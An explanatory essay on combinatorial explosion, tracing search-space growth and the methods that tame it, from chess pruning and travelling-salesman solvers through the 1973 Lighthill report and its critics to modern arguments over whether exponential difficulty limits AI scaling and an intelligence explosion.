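# Combinatorial Explosion from the Lighthill Report to Modern Doubts about AI Scaling

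## How search spaces grow and what shrinks them

A combinatorial explosion is exponential or faster growth in the number of possible cases as a problem gets larger. It occurs when a solution has many parts and the options for each part multiply, as in the moves of a chess game, the order of stops on a delivery round, or the settings of a row of switches. A problem only slightly larger than one a computer solves instantly can have more cases than all the world's computers could list. The search space is the set of all candidate solutions, or of all sequences of steps that a method might have to examine.

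In a 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill named the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the disappointments in artificial intelligence. People now use similar reasoning to argue that AI cannot scale far and that testing cannot make its behaviour safe. These arguments start from the size of a search space, but size matters less when a good method can skip most of the space. How much it can skip varies enormously from problem to problem.

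### Counting the cases

Three formulas cover most of the search spaces discussed below. A sequence of $d$ choices with $b$ options at each step has $b^d$ possible outcomes. The average number of options per step, $b$, is called the branching factor. The number of possible prompts to a language model grows this way with prompt length. A set of $n$ items has $2^n$ subsets, because each item is either in or out, and the items can be ordered in $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ ways. The number of pairs among $n$ items grows much more slowly, as a polynomial, though people often loosely call that exponential too.

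| $n$ | Pairs, $n(n-1)/2$ | Subsets, $2^n$ | Orderings, $n!$ | Sequences with 35 options a step, $35^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 3.6 million | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 20 | 190 | 1.05 million | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 60 | 1,770 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | $8.3 \times 10^{81}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{92}$ |

Applied mathematicians also encountered this growth. Richard Bellman, working on planning problems in the 1950s, called one form of it the "curse of dimensionality". If a problem has $d$ variables and a grid needs ten values for each, the grid has $10^d$ points. In operations research, the standard example became the travelling salesman problem, which Julia Robinson gave that name in print in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation. The problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of $n$ cities once. There are $(n-1)!/2$ possible tours,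 since the starting city and the direction of travel don't affect the length.

Faster hardware helps very little against such numbers. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so each further move of look-ahead, by either player, multiplies the work by 35. A computer a thousand times faster can look only $\log 1000 / \log 35 \approx 1.9$ moves further ahead in the same time. The same speed-up lets a program that tries every subset handle ten more items, and one that tries every tour of 20 cities handle two more cities. A method whose work grows as $n^2$ could handle a problem about 32 times as large.

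The best-known figure of this kind comes from Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Claude Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly $10^3$ possibilities for a move by White and a reply by Black. A typical game has forty such pairs, giving $(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120}$ variations. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. (The division in fact gives about $10^{106}$ years, but the search is infeasible either way.) Hsu (2025), in the lecture notes *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, estimates that a modern machine with 100,000 cores might run $10^8$ times faster. That speedup would let it search only about five moves deeper, counting each side's moves separately.

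### The same answer from a smaller search

Shannon proposed a program that would look ahead a few moves rather than play games out to the end. It would score each position it reached with a rough formula and assume that each side picks its best move. The scoring formula is a heuristic, a rule that guides a search to promising options without guaranteeing the best answer. Shannon's "Type A" program examined every move to the chosen depth, while "Type B" followed only the promising ones, which saved work but risked missing a good move.

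Alpha-beta pruning, a technique from the following decade, reduces the search without changing the move chosen. Suppose a program playing White has established that move A leaves the game level at worst. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines wins Black a rook. That reply already makes B worse than A, so the program can reject B without examining Black's other 34 replies. A search eight moves ahead has $35^8$ final positions, about 2.3 trillion. If the program always examines the strongest move first, it needs to score only $2 \times 35^4 - 1$ of them, about 3 million. With moves in random order the count is nearer 2 billion, and in the worst order the program saves nothing, so a good heuristic for guessing strong moves still helps. The growth remains exponential, but in the best case the effective branching factor falls from 35 to about 6.

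For the travelling salesman the saving comes from a different observation. Once the salesman has visited a certain set of cities and stands in the last of them, the best way to finish depends only on which cities remain. The order of the earlier visits is irrelevant, so a program can keep the shortest route to that point and throw the others away. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp, and independently Bellman, turned this into a method. Let $C(S,j)$ be the length of the shortest path that leaves the starting city, passes through every city in the set $S$ and ends at city $j$. Then

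$$C(S,j) = \min_{k \in S,\, k \neq j} \big[\, C(S \setminus \{j\},\, k) + d(k,j) \,\big],$$

where $d(k,j)$ is the distance from $k$ to $j$. The program fills in the values for small sets first and builds the larger ones from them. Bellman's name for this way of working, solving each overlapping subproblem once and reusing the result, was dynamic programming. It takes on the order of $n^2 2^n$ steps. For 20 cities that is about $4 \times 10^8$, against $19!/2 \approx 6 \times 10^{16}$ tours. At a billion steps a second, the first takes under half a second and the second about two years.

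These numbers explain a claim that still circulates, that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes it from the Washington Post. Checking all $21!/2$ tours at a billion a second would indeed take about 800 years. But dynamic programming needs only about two billion steps, which take seconds. William Cook, one of the Waterloo researchers, wrote in the abstract of a talk at IBS, South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, that modern methods solve the problem quickly on an iPhone.

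The work in dynamic programming still doubles with every added city, reaching $10^{34}$ steps at 100 cities. The records for larger problems come from the cutting-plane method, which George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson introduced in 1954 to solve a 49-city problem. The method first relaxes the rules so that the salesman may travel half of one road and half of another, provided that the fractions arriving at each city add up to one, and likewise those leaving it. Linear programming solves this easier problem quickly. Since every genuine tour also obeys the relaxed rules, the length of the relaxed answer is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. The solver then raises the bound by adding rules that all genuine tours satisfy but the current answer breaks, such as a ban on separate loops. If progress stalls, the solver splits the problem in two, with a given road included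 in one half and excluded from the other, and continues on each. When the bound reaches the length of a tour already found, that tour is proved optimal without examining all the others.

Researchers used Concorde, a solver of this type, to find the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove that it was the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the computation to 2005–06. The South Korean problem has slightly fewer stops and roughly $2 \times 10^{367{,}308}$ tours. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the University of Waterloo team used a heuristic program, LKH, to find very good tours, and Concorde to prove that no tour is even a second shorter than the best of them.

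The larger record is a tour of 109,399 stars, reported in University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*. The team also solved a version with 119,614 stars but thinks counting it would be cheating, since the extra points form an outer rim. The 109,399-star tour took 128 days of processor time. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 years of processor time, though it had fewer than half as many points and a vastly smaller search space. The number of possible tours was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, even within one family of problems and with much the same software.

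### Settling for nearly the best

About 200 of the 250 years of computing time for the British pubs went into splitting the problem into cases to complete the proof that the tour was the shortest. A salesman may not need that proof. A program that only wants a good tour can start with any route and keep making exchanges that shorten it. Taken alone, though, such heuristics don't show how much shorter the best tour might be.

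Approximation algorithms guarantee in advance how far their answer can be from the best one. In 1976, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast method whose tour is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Nobody beat that factor until 2020, and then only by $1/10^{36}$, according to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026).

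Heuristics usually do far better than that, and the lower bound from linear programming shows how much better on a given problem. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks the best known tour of 1,904,711 towns and research bases across the Earth. That tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long and at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. Yuichi Nagata shortened it by 44 metres in October 2025. The tour of 1.33 billion stars in the university's *1,331,906,450 Stars* is at most 0.38% longer than the optimum, and the team suspects that most of the remaining gap comes from a weak lower bound.

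### What NP-hardness means

The travelling salesman problem is nonetheless NP-hard, which seems to conflict with these records. Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the problems that a fast method can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. Finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another looks hopeless, as Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), but anyone can check a list of 300 names. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every instance of even one NP-hard problem.

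NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances of a given size and doesn't describe the typical instances people meet in practice. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed maps on which the cutting-plane method needs exponentially many of its rules against separate loops. Concorde's running time on these maps also grew exponentially. The maps were deliberately built to be hard, unlike the pub and chip problems behind the record tours, which took a lot of work but could be solved.

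The NP-hardness of the travelling salesman problem also concerns exact answers. Finding a tour within 0.05% of the best is a different problem, and often a much easier one. But accepting an approximate answer does not always avoid NP-hardness. For the friends problem, theorists have proved that finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case.

Finally, it describes growth as the size increases without limit, so it does not measure the difficulty of a single problem of fixed size, such as chess on the ordinary board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an $n \times n$ board takes time exponential in $n$, a stronger result than NP-hardness. Programs have still beaten the best human players at ordinary chess without playing perfectly.

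### P versus NP in December 2026

The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow reviewed it. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026, Axios). AI systems have changed a lot around the question within two months.

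In October OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that, for some constant $c$ above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method that, for any $c$ above zero, takes fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps once $n$ is large enough. OpenAI's method, explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), has an exponent of order $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$.

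That result is historic, but the saving is small. At a million variables, with logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant left out, the exponent is still about $0.97n$. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow expects that no algorithm derived from this one will ever outperform the solvers engineers already use. The result also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, for which the best exact methods with a guaranteed running time still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

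The November result points toward P ≠ NP. Both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, and raised it to 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He now thinks a proof is not far off. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines, because the algebraic technique does not apply to ordinary computation. Neither answer would necessarily change practice, since a proof that P = NP might come with a method too slow to use, and solvers could still work on the problems people care about if P ≠ NP.

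The algebraic result concerns two formulas that are almost the same. The determinant of an $n \times n$ table of numbers is a sum of $n!$ products, one for each ordering, with a minus sign on half of them. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. For a table of 1,000 rows, each has about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ terms. Gaussian elimination, a method from school algebra, computes the determinant in about $n^3$ steps, because the signs make most of the work cancel. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial.

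A large search space rules out checking every candidate, but it does not show that a problem is hard. Fifty cities have about $3 \times 10^{62}$ round trips and $3.6 \times 10^{81}$ ways to join them all into one road network without loops. Yet the shortest network is easier to find than the shortest round trip, because it can be built by repeatedly adding the shortest road that does not close a loop.

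## The Lighthill report and the first AI winter

James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, specialized in fluid dynamics and had no background in AI. Applications for AI grants were multiplying, and Brian Flowers, who headed the Science Research Council, wanted an outsider's opinion to help the Council decide which to support. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the Council published it in early 1973, with comments by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill called his survey a lay person's personal view after two months of reading and correspondence. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found an estimate of £491.40 in expenses for 39 days' work.

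Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines for practical jobs such as reading print, translating or proving theorems. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system. The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". This category included hand-eye machines and programs that played chess, solved puzzles or stacked blocks, which researchers built neither for practical use nor to explain the brain. Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped, and that B had done much worse. Without B, he saw little reason to treat AI as one subject.

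### Lighthill's argument

Lighthill blamed a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He was referring to the growth in the number of ways to combine the facts a program stores. He thought this growth was an obstacle to any program that had to organise a large body of knowledge for itself.

Automatic theorem proving shows the problem most clearly. Logicians had methods that would eventually find a proof of any provable statement in a standard system of logic, and in the 1950s researchers hoped that computers would make these methods practical. A theorem-proving program starts from axioms and keeps combining statements to derive new ones. Suppose it has 20 axioms and every pair of statements yields one more. It has 210 statements after one round, about 22,000 after two, 241 million after three and $3 \times 10^{16}$ after four. A computer that can barely complete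 the third round would have to be about 120 million times faster to complete the fourth. Lighthill wrote that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

Lighthill applied the same reasoning to speech. He thought a program could learn to recognise words from many different speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. There are 100,000 strings of five digits, but 2,000 words allow $3.2 \times 10^{16}$ strings of five. General problem-solving programs, which were supposed to handle any puzzle stated in the right form, had also disappointed him whenever people tried them on real problems.

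The program that impressed Lighthill most was written by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT. It could discuss blocks on a simulated table in ordinary English and rearrange them on command. Even simple commands can be ambiguous. "Put the pyramid on the block in the box" may mean that the pyramid goes onto a block that is in the box, or that a pyramid now on the block goes into the box. A command of this form with five phrases like "on the block" has 42 grammatical readings, and one with ten has 16,796. Winograd's program could rule readings out by checking the table, because it had a complete description of its very small world. Lighthill noted that even for this world, a large computer was only just sufficient for a slow conversation. He wrote that extending the methods to a much wider subject "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

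Lighthill agreed that heuristics could reduce the search, and that nothing else had worked. But he defined a heuristic program as one that stores and uses a large amount of knowledge from human experience with that type of problem. A program looking for a path through a network, for instance, needed a person's estimate of how near each point was to the goal. The best chess programs had reached the level of a county club player. Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had devised their formulas for scoring positions, writing that "the intelligence contribution is human", while the machine contributed speed.

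Lighthill was pessimistic about general AI because programs relied on human knowledge to limit the combinatorial explosion. If people must supply the heuristics, and each set fits only one kind of problem, then success in chess or chemistry does little for the next field. He expected specialised programs to keep improving while a general-purpose program remained "as remote as ever".

### What his critics disputed

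None of the critics disputed the mathematics. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote that $n$ alternatives at each of $r$ steps give $n^r$ paths to search. He considered this combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against category B. But he wrote that AI researchers had known about the problem for years, and that the subject would be dull if computers could achieve intelligence by running huge random searches.

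John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, made the same objection in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He wrote that the field had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is by its usual meaning "a device for reducing this explosion". Shannon's 1950 chess paper supports this objection, since it already proposed ways around the explosion. McCarthy conceded that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. So Lighthill had a point about those hopes, but he was wrong to suggest that the field as a whole had overlooked the problem.

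Sutherland thought it beside the point that people wrote the heuristics, because one aim of category B was to work out how to express knowledge so that a program could use it, whoever supplied it. McCarthy added that most researchers expected to need better ways of representing knowledge before programs could make much progress in acquiring it for themselves. Neither claimed that programs could already do so. Sutherland wrote that no solution was in sight to the problem of making a program create its own heuristics, so Lighthill's premise still held as a description of 1972.

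Lighthill doubted that heuristics could ever cope with very large stores of knowledge. Sutherland called this doubt "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. His objection was the strongest of the replies, because Lighthill had shown that exhaustive search fails on large problems but had no comparable argument about search guided by heuristics, only 25 years of disappointing examples.

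Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions, but raised a question that he thought Lighthill had neglected. Are there general principles for using heuristics, which hold across many applications? Needham named one, a theorem that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute had published in 1968. It concerns a search for the shortest path. For each point $x$ that the program reaches, it computes

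$$f(x) = g(x) + h(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the length of the path so far and $h(x)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program always extends the path with the smallest total. If $h$ never overestimates, the first complete path it selects is the shortest, because every unfinished path already has a total at least as large and could not end up shorter.

The straight-line distance to the destination is such an estimate on a road map, since no road is shorter. One formula gives this distance on every map, so nobody has to judge how near each town is to the goal, as Lighthill had supposed someone must. But the theorem doesn't provide a good estimate for a new kind of problem, and a search that uses a poor one can still grow exponentially. Needham himself doubted that many more such principles remained to be found.

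Donald Michie, who had founded the machine intelligence group at Edinburgh, disagreed with Lighthill. His comments listed theorems about guided search, methods of pruning (alpha-beta among them) and several kinds of learning, including programs that adjust their own parameters. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. In his view, the proper bridge between automation and brain science was a theory of intelligence, and it was a mistake to judge the field by its robots. Michie also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without asking for their opinions. Lighthill's three categories may have come from Michie, who had drawn a similar map of the field in an earlier report to the Council. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have based his own map on it, directly or indirectly.

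In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three opponents, McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory. The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the very largest computers. That fits his view that combinatorial explosion would cancel out gains in computing power. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled trying to show that slow progress was no reason to abandon a science by pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own field included turbulence, replied that it was time to give up on that too. McCarthy was "completely floored", and disappointed when the BBC cut the exchange,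 since viewers might have used it to judge how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

### What the report did to funding

Many histories date the first "AI winter", a period of shrinking funds and interest, from the report's publication. There is a good case for this in Britain, where funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, according to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, and large-scale support returned only with the government's Alvey programme in the 1980s. The official reviewer of the programme's AI part estimated that it had added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI research, which suggests that the community had been small.

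It is less clear that Lighthill's reasoning caused the cuts. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Martin Lam (1990), who had sat on a research funding board as a civil servant, recalled seeing both there and on a jury that members with no firm opinion tended to side with anyone who had one. He thought the report had most of its influence this way, through its reputation among the great majority who had not read it. A committee could turn against AI knowing only that an eminent mathematician had judged it unfavourably.

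The Council presented the report as independent, but Agar's research in Lighthill's papers showed that it had given him a preliminary steer. Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC System 10, and Bushell suggests that the cost worried the Council. Agar also traces Lighthill's hostility to category B to his career-long belief that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. That belief gave him reason to dislike category B even without the problem of combinatorial explosion.

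Edinburgh's AI researchers were also divided. They competed for computer time and disagreed over who should do the administration. Gregory left in 1970, two years before Lighthill wrote. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had moved to Edinburgh with him, largely took Lighthill's side in one of the published comments, then left for Sussex in 1974. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that these difficulties had driven both men away and that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by prompting a reorganisation, a view that was convenient for him. That same year Needham, his ally in 1973, co-wrote a review recommending a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

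In the United States the cuts had other causes, some older than the report. Funding for machine translation had already shrunk after a critical review by the National Academy of Sciences in 1966. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department, the main funder of the large AI laboratories, to support only research with direct military relevance. McCarthy blamed the amendment for a shift to short-term projects that produced little of lasting value. He doubted that the Lighthill report had done much harm outside Britain.

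There may not have been a general AI winter in the 1970s. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the AI community grew steadily through the decade. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Haigh's lecture slides. These figures don't rule out cuts at the leading laboratories, since joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory. TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed Haigh, summarises his view as a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while the wider field expanded. Haigh dates the real winter to the collapse of the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

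### The forecast and what came after

Lighthill made predictions for the next 25 years, to 1997, and declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. He expected the best results where researchers used detailed knowledge of a particular problem, and thought AI would split into separate fields. He was arguing against scientists who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, or that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

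Lam checked Lighthill's forecast in 1990 and found it more right than wrong. No product on the market could yet take dictation of ordinary speech, and the successful programs were specialised. One of them, XCON, used 20,000 to 30,000 rules to configure computer systems for their manufacturer. Lam thought such programs showed that Lighthill had underestimated how much human knowledge and clever shortcuts could help against the combinatorial explosion. But he agreed with Lighthill about general AI, and wrote that few people still believed AI was destined to surpass human capability.

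Lighthill's forecast was less accurate in its last few years. He had called recognising handwriting "completely out of reach", but from 1996 banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling dictation software that transcribed continuous speech. Such programs used dynamic programming, the method that shortens the search in the travelling salesman problem, to avoid considering every string of words separately. Both the handwriting and speech programs also learned much of their behaviour from recorded examples.

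Lighthill had recommended chess as a test for choosing between his view and the grander predictions. McCarthy had bet £250 that a program would beat the Scottish master David Levy by 1978, and lost. In May 1997, two months before the 25 years were up, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It worked in much the way Lighthill had described. Engineers and grandmasters built its scoring formula, special chips examined about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess.

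Lighthill had underrated speed. If a program of the early 1970s examined about 500 positions a second, Deep Blue was 400,000 times faster. With an effective branching factor of 6, that speedup adds only about seven moves of look-ahead, counting each side's moves separately. The explosion cancelled most of the gain, as he had predicted, but seven more moves were enough. McCarthy had also been wrong, since he had expected even master-level chess to require programs that understood general patterns of play.

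AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, undermined Lighthill's premise about human knowledge, which Deep Blue had left intact. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, a search procedure and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. At first these estimates were worthless. AlphaZero played against itself, using the network to guide its search, and then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had favored and the result of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

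After nine hours of this training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 60 million, so its advantage lay in choosing which positions to examine. The same method also learned Go and shogi. Lighthill thought people had to supply the chess knowledge, but they designed only the learning process, and AlphaZero acquired the knowledge from its training games.

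The idea was already in use in the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that adjusted the weights in its own scoring formula. Michie's list of achievements included learning of this kind. Lighthill wrote that learning programs were not considered applicable to chess "at present". That was fair in 1972, but he used it to draw a conclusion about the next 25 years.

Games have fixed rules and a clear result, which makes them unusually easy to learn from. Language models are a better test of Lighthill's claim about general-purpose programs, and they have proved it wrong. A single model can translate, write software, solve mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject, while Winograd's program was limited to a table of blocks. The model learns by adjusting billions of numbers to predict the next piece of text. Much of what it learns comes from human experience, so it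 is still a heuristic program by Lighthill's definition. But people wrote most of its training text for one another, and nobody had to turn it into rules for each new subject.

The other premise, that unguided search does not scale, still holds. With an untrained network, AlphaZero would face the same $35^d$ sequences of moves as any other program, with no guidance on which to try. Theorem provers that combine axioms blindly are no more practical than they were in 1972, and successful provers now use learned models to suggest the next step. Lighthill also correctly predicted that no general-purpose program of the kind he doubted would appear in the 20th century.

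## Does exponential difficulty limit how far AI can scale?

Most sceptics since Lighthill place the obstacle later than he did. They allow that machines may one day match people, but expect each further improvement to be so much harder than the last that progress has to slow down. They usually argue against the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to design better AI would set off rapid, self-reinforcing improvement. A smaller group argues that machines cannot even learn to behave like people, however much computing power and data they get.

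### Does an intelligence explosion need P = NP?

The philosopher David Chalmers defended Good's hypothesis in 2010. Part of the defence was that people would probably build human-level AI by an "extendible method", one that they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, replied with a theorem. According to McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. McDermott's definition was demanding. Each round of improvement had to yield a program that solves, in polynomial time, every problem of a given size in some NP-complete class, and the size had to grow from round to round. (An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard one that itself belongs to NP.)

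Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, agreed that P probably differs from NP but thought it didn't matter. An intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, and people can't solve NP-complete problems quickly either. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott accepted this rebuttal. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, answered a similar argument from the logician Selmer Bringsjord by pointing out that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall in the same computational class, and nobody has given a reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that class.

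A looser version of the argument, which doesn't rely on a theorem, holds that important problems are so hard that a much better mind would solve only slightly larger ones and gain little. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, listed the premises this requires and rejected nearly all of them. For many tasks, an approximate answer is enough or the worst case never arises. An agent that faces the same growth in difficulty as its rivals can still run faster code or buy more computers. A slightly better solution can be worth far more than a rival's, and small advantages compound. AI systems can also be copied, so a second AlphaZero can be set up on another computer without the 15 years of training that a human Go champion needs.

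Buying more computers is the weakest of these replies because, where growth really is exponential, even a thousandfold speed-up adds little to the size of problem a program can handle. The strongest reply is that approximate answers are good enough, because if that is true, the exponential cost doesn't apply to the task at all.

### Diminishing returns

Even if no single task is out of reach, increasing intelligence might take steadily more work. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued this in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet they can't model most molecules exactly, and the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the molecule's size. Suppose, by analogy, that designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes $N^2$ units of work. An early version of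 Naam's post concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen objected that the AI could do better by copying itself. In the current version, the successor is 40% *more* intelligent than its designer, the next is 19% more intelligent than that, and the gains keep shrinking as the total approaches a doubling.

The revised figures follow from a simple model in which building level $N$ takes $N^2$ units of work. Designers at level 1 do 4 units in one generation, enough to build level 2, and designers at level $N$ do $4N$ units. If each generation starts from scratch, designers at level $N$ build level $\sqrt{4N} = 2\sqrt{N}$. The levels run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and approach 4, where designers can build only designers at their own level.

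Small changes to the model remove the ceiling. If each generation adds its work to what earlier ones did, the total grows at a rate of $4N$, so

$$\frac{d(N^2)}{dt} = 4N, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = 2.$$

Intelligence then rises in a straight line without limit. If each generation starts afresh but has twice the computing power of the one before, intelligence doubles every time.

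| Assumption, with cost $N^2$ throughout | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start afresh, fixed computing power | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | Approach 4 |
| Build on earlier work, fixed computing power | 1 | 2.24 | 3.73 | 5.37 | 7.10 | Add about 2 each time |
| Start afresh, computing power doubles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Double each time |

Naam's ceiling depends on two unrealistic assumptions, that each generation starts from scratch and that computing power stays fixed. Researchers reuse code, data and published methods, and Naam acknowledged in a follow-up post that the calculation left out better hardware. The argument would be stronger if difficulty grew faster. If each extra level of intelligence doubled the computation required, doubling computing power every generation would add only about one level each time. Nobody has measured how fast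 the difficulty grows, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

Skill at chess, at least, has an agreed measure, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their games. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s on. Over more than 30 years, the ratings rose in a nearly straight line while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. This is roughly what one would expect if looking each further move ahead multiplies the computation required and adds a similar number of points.

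Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If intelligence $I$ grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches only about $T \log T$ after time $T$. Chalmers's argument relies on a "proportionality thesis", which makes a designer who is 10% more intelligent able to build systems that are 10% more intelligent. If the growth rate is proportional to $I$ itself, the result is exponential. Starting both models at level 2, with the constants set to 1, gives

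$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \log I \;\Rightarrow\; I(100) \approx 500, \qquad\qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = I \;\Rightarrow\; I(100) \approx 5 \times 10^{43}.$$

Chalmers admitted he had no knockdown argument that AI far beyond human intelligence is possible. He thought the prospects for an explosion might depend largely on whether the thesis holds and on what the range of possible intelligent systems is like. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such growth assumptions are undersupported. Felten thought diminishing returns in machine design "very plausible" but didn't claim to know, and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. That burden seems fair, but diminishing returns are a weaker reason to expect AI to stop improving than to doubt an explosion, since even $T \log T$ has no upper limit.

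The chess data are measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Branwen gave the example of a 2016 chess program rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Ignoring draws, it should win 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches. A lead of 100 points would produce the same 99.8% over a match of 101 games. This rebuts the claim that a slightly more skilful AI would have only slightly more influence. It doesn't answer Felten's question about design, because winning more games doesn't make a program better at building its successor.

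### The proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) support the argument against learning human behaviour with a proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them. Each situation is a string of $n$ bits. Dr. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses humanlike behaviour in new situations slightly more often than chance would. The margin over chance may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some constant $d$. The theorem states that no fast method can do this for every set of examples, even when a suitable program exists.

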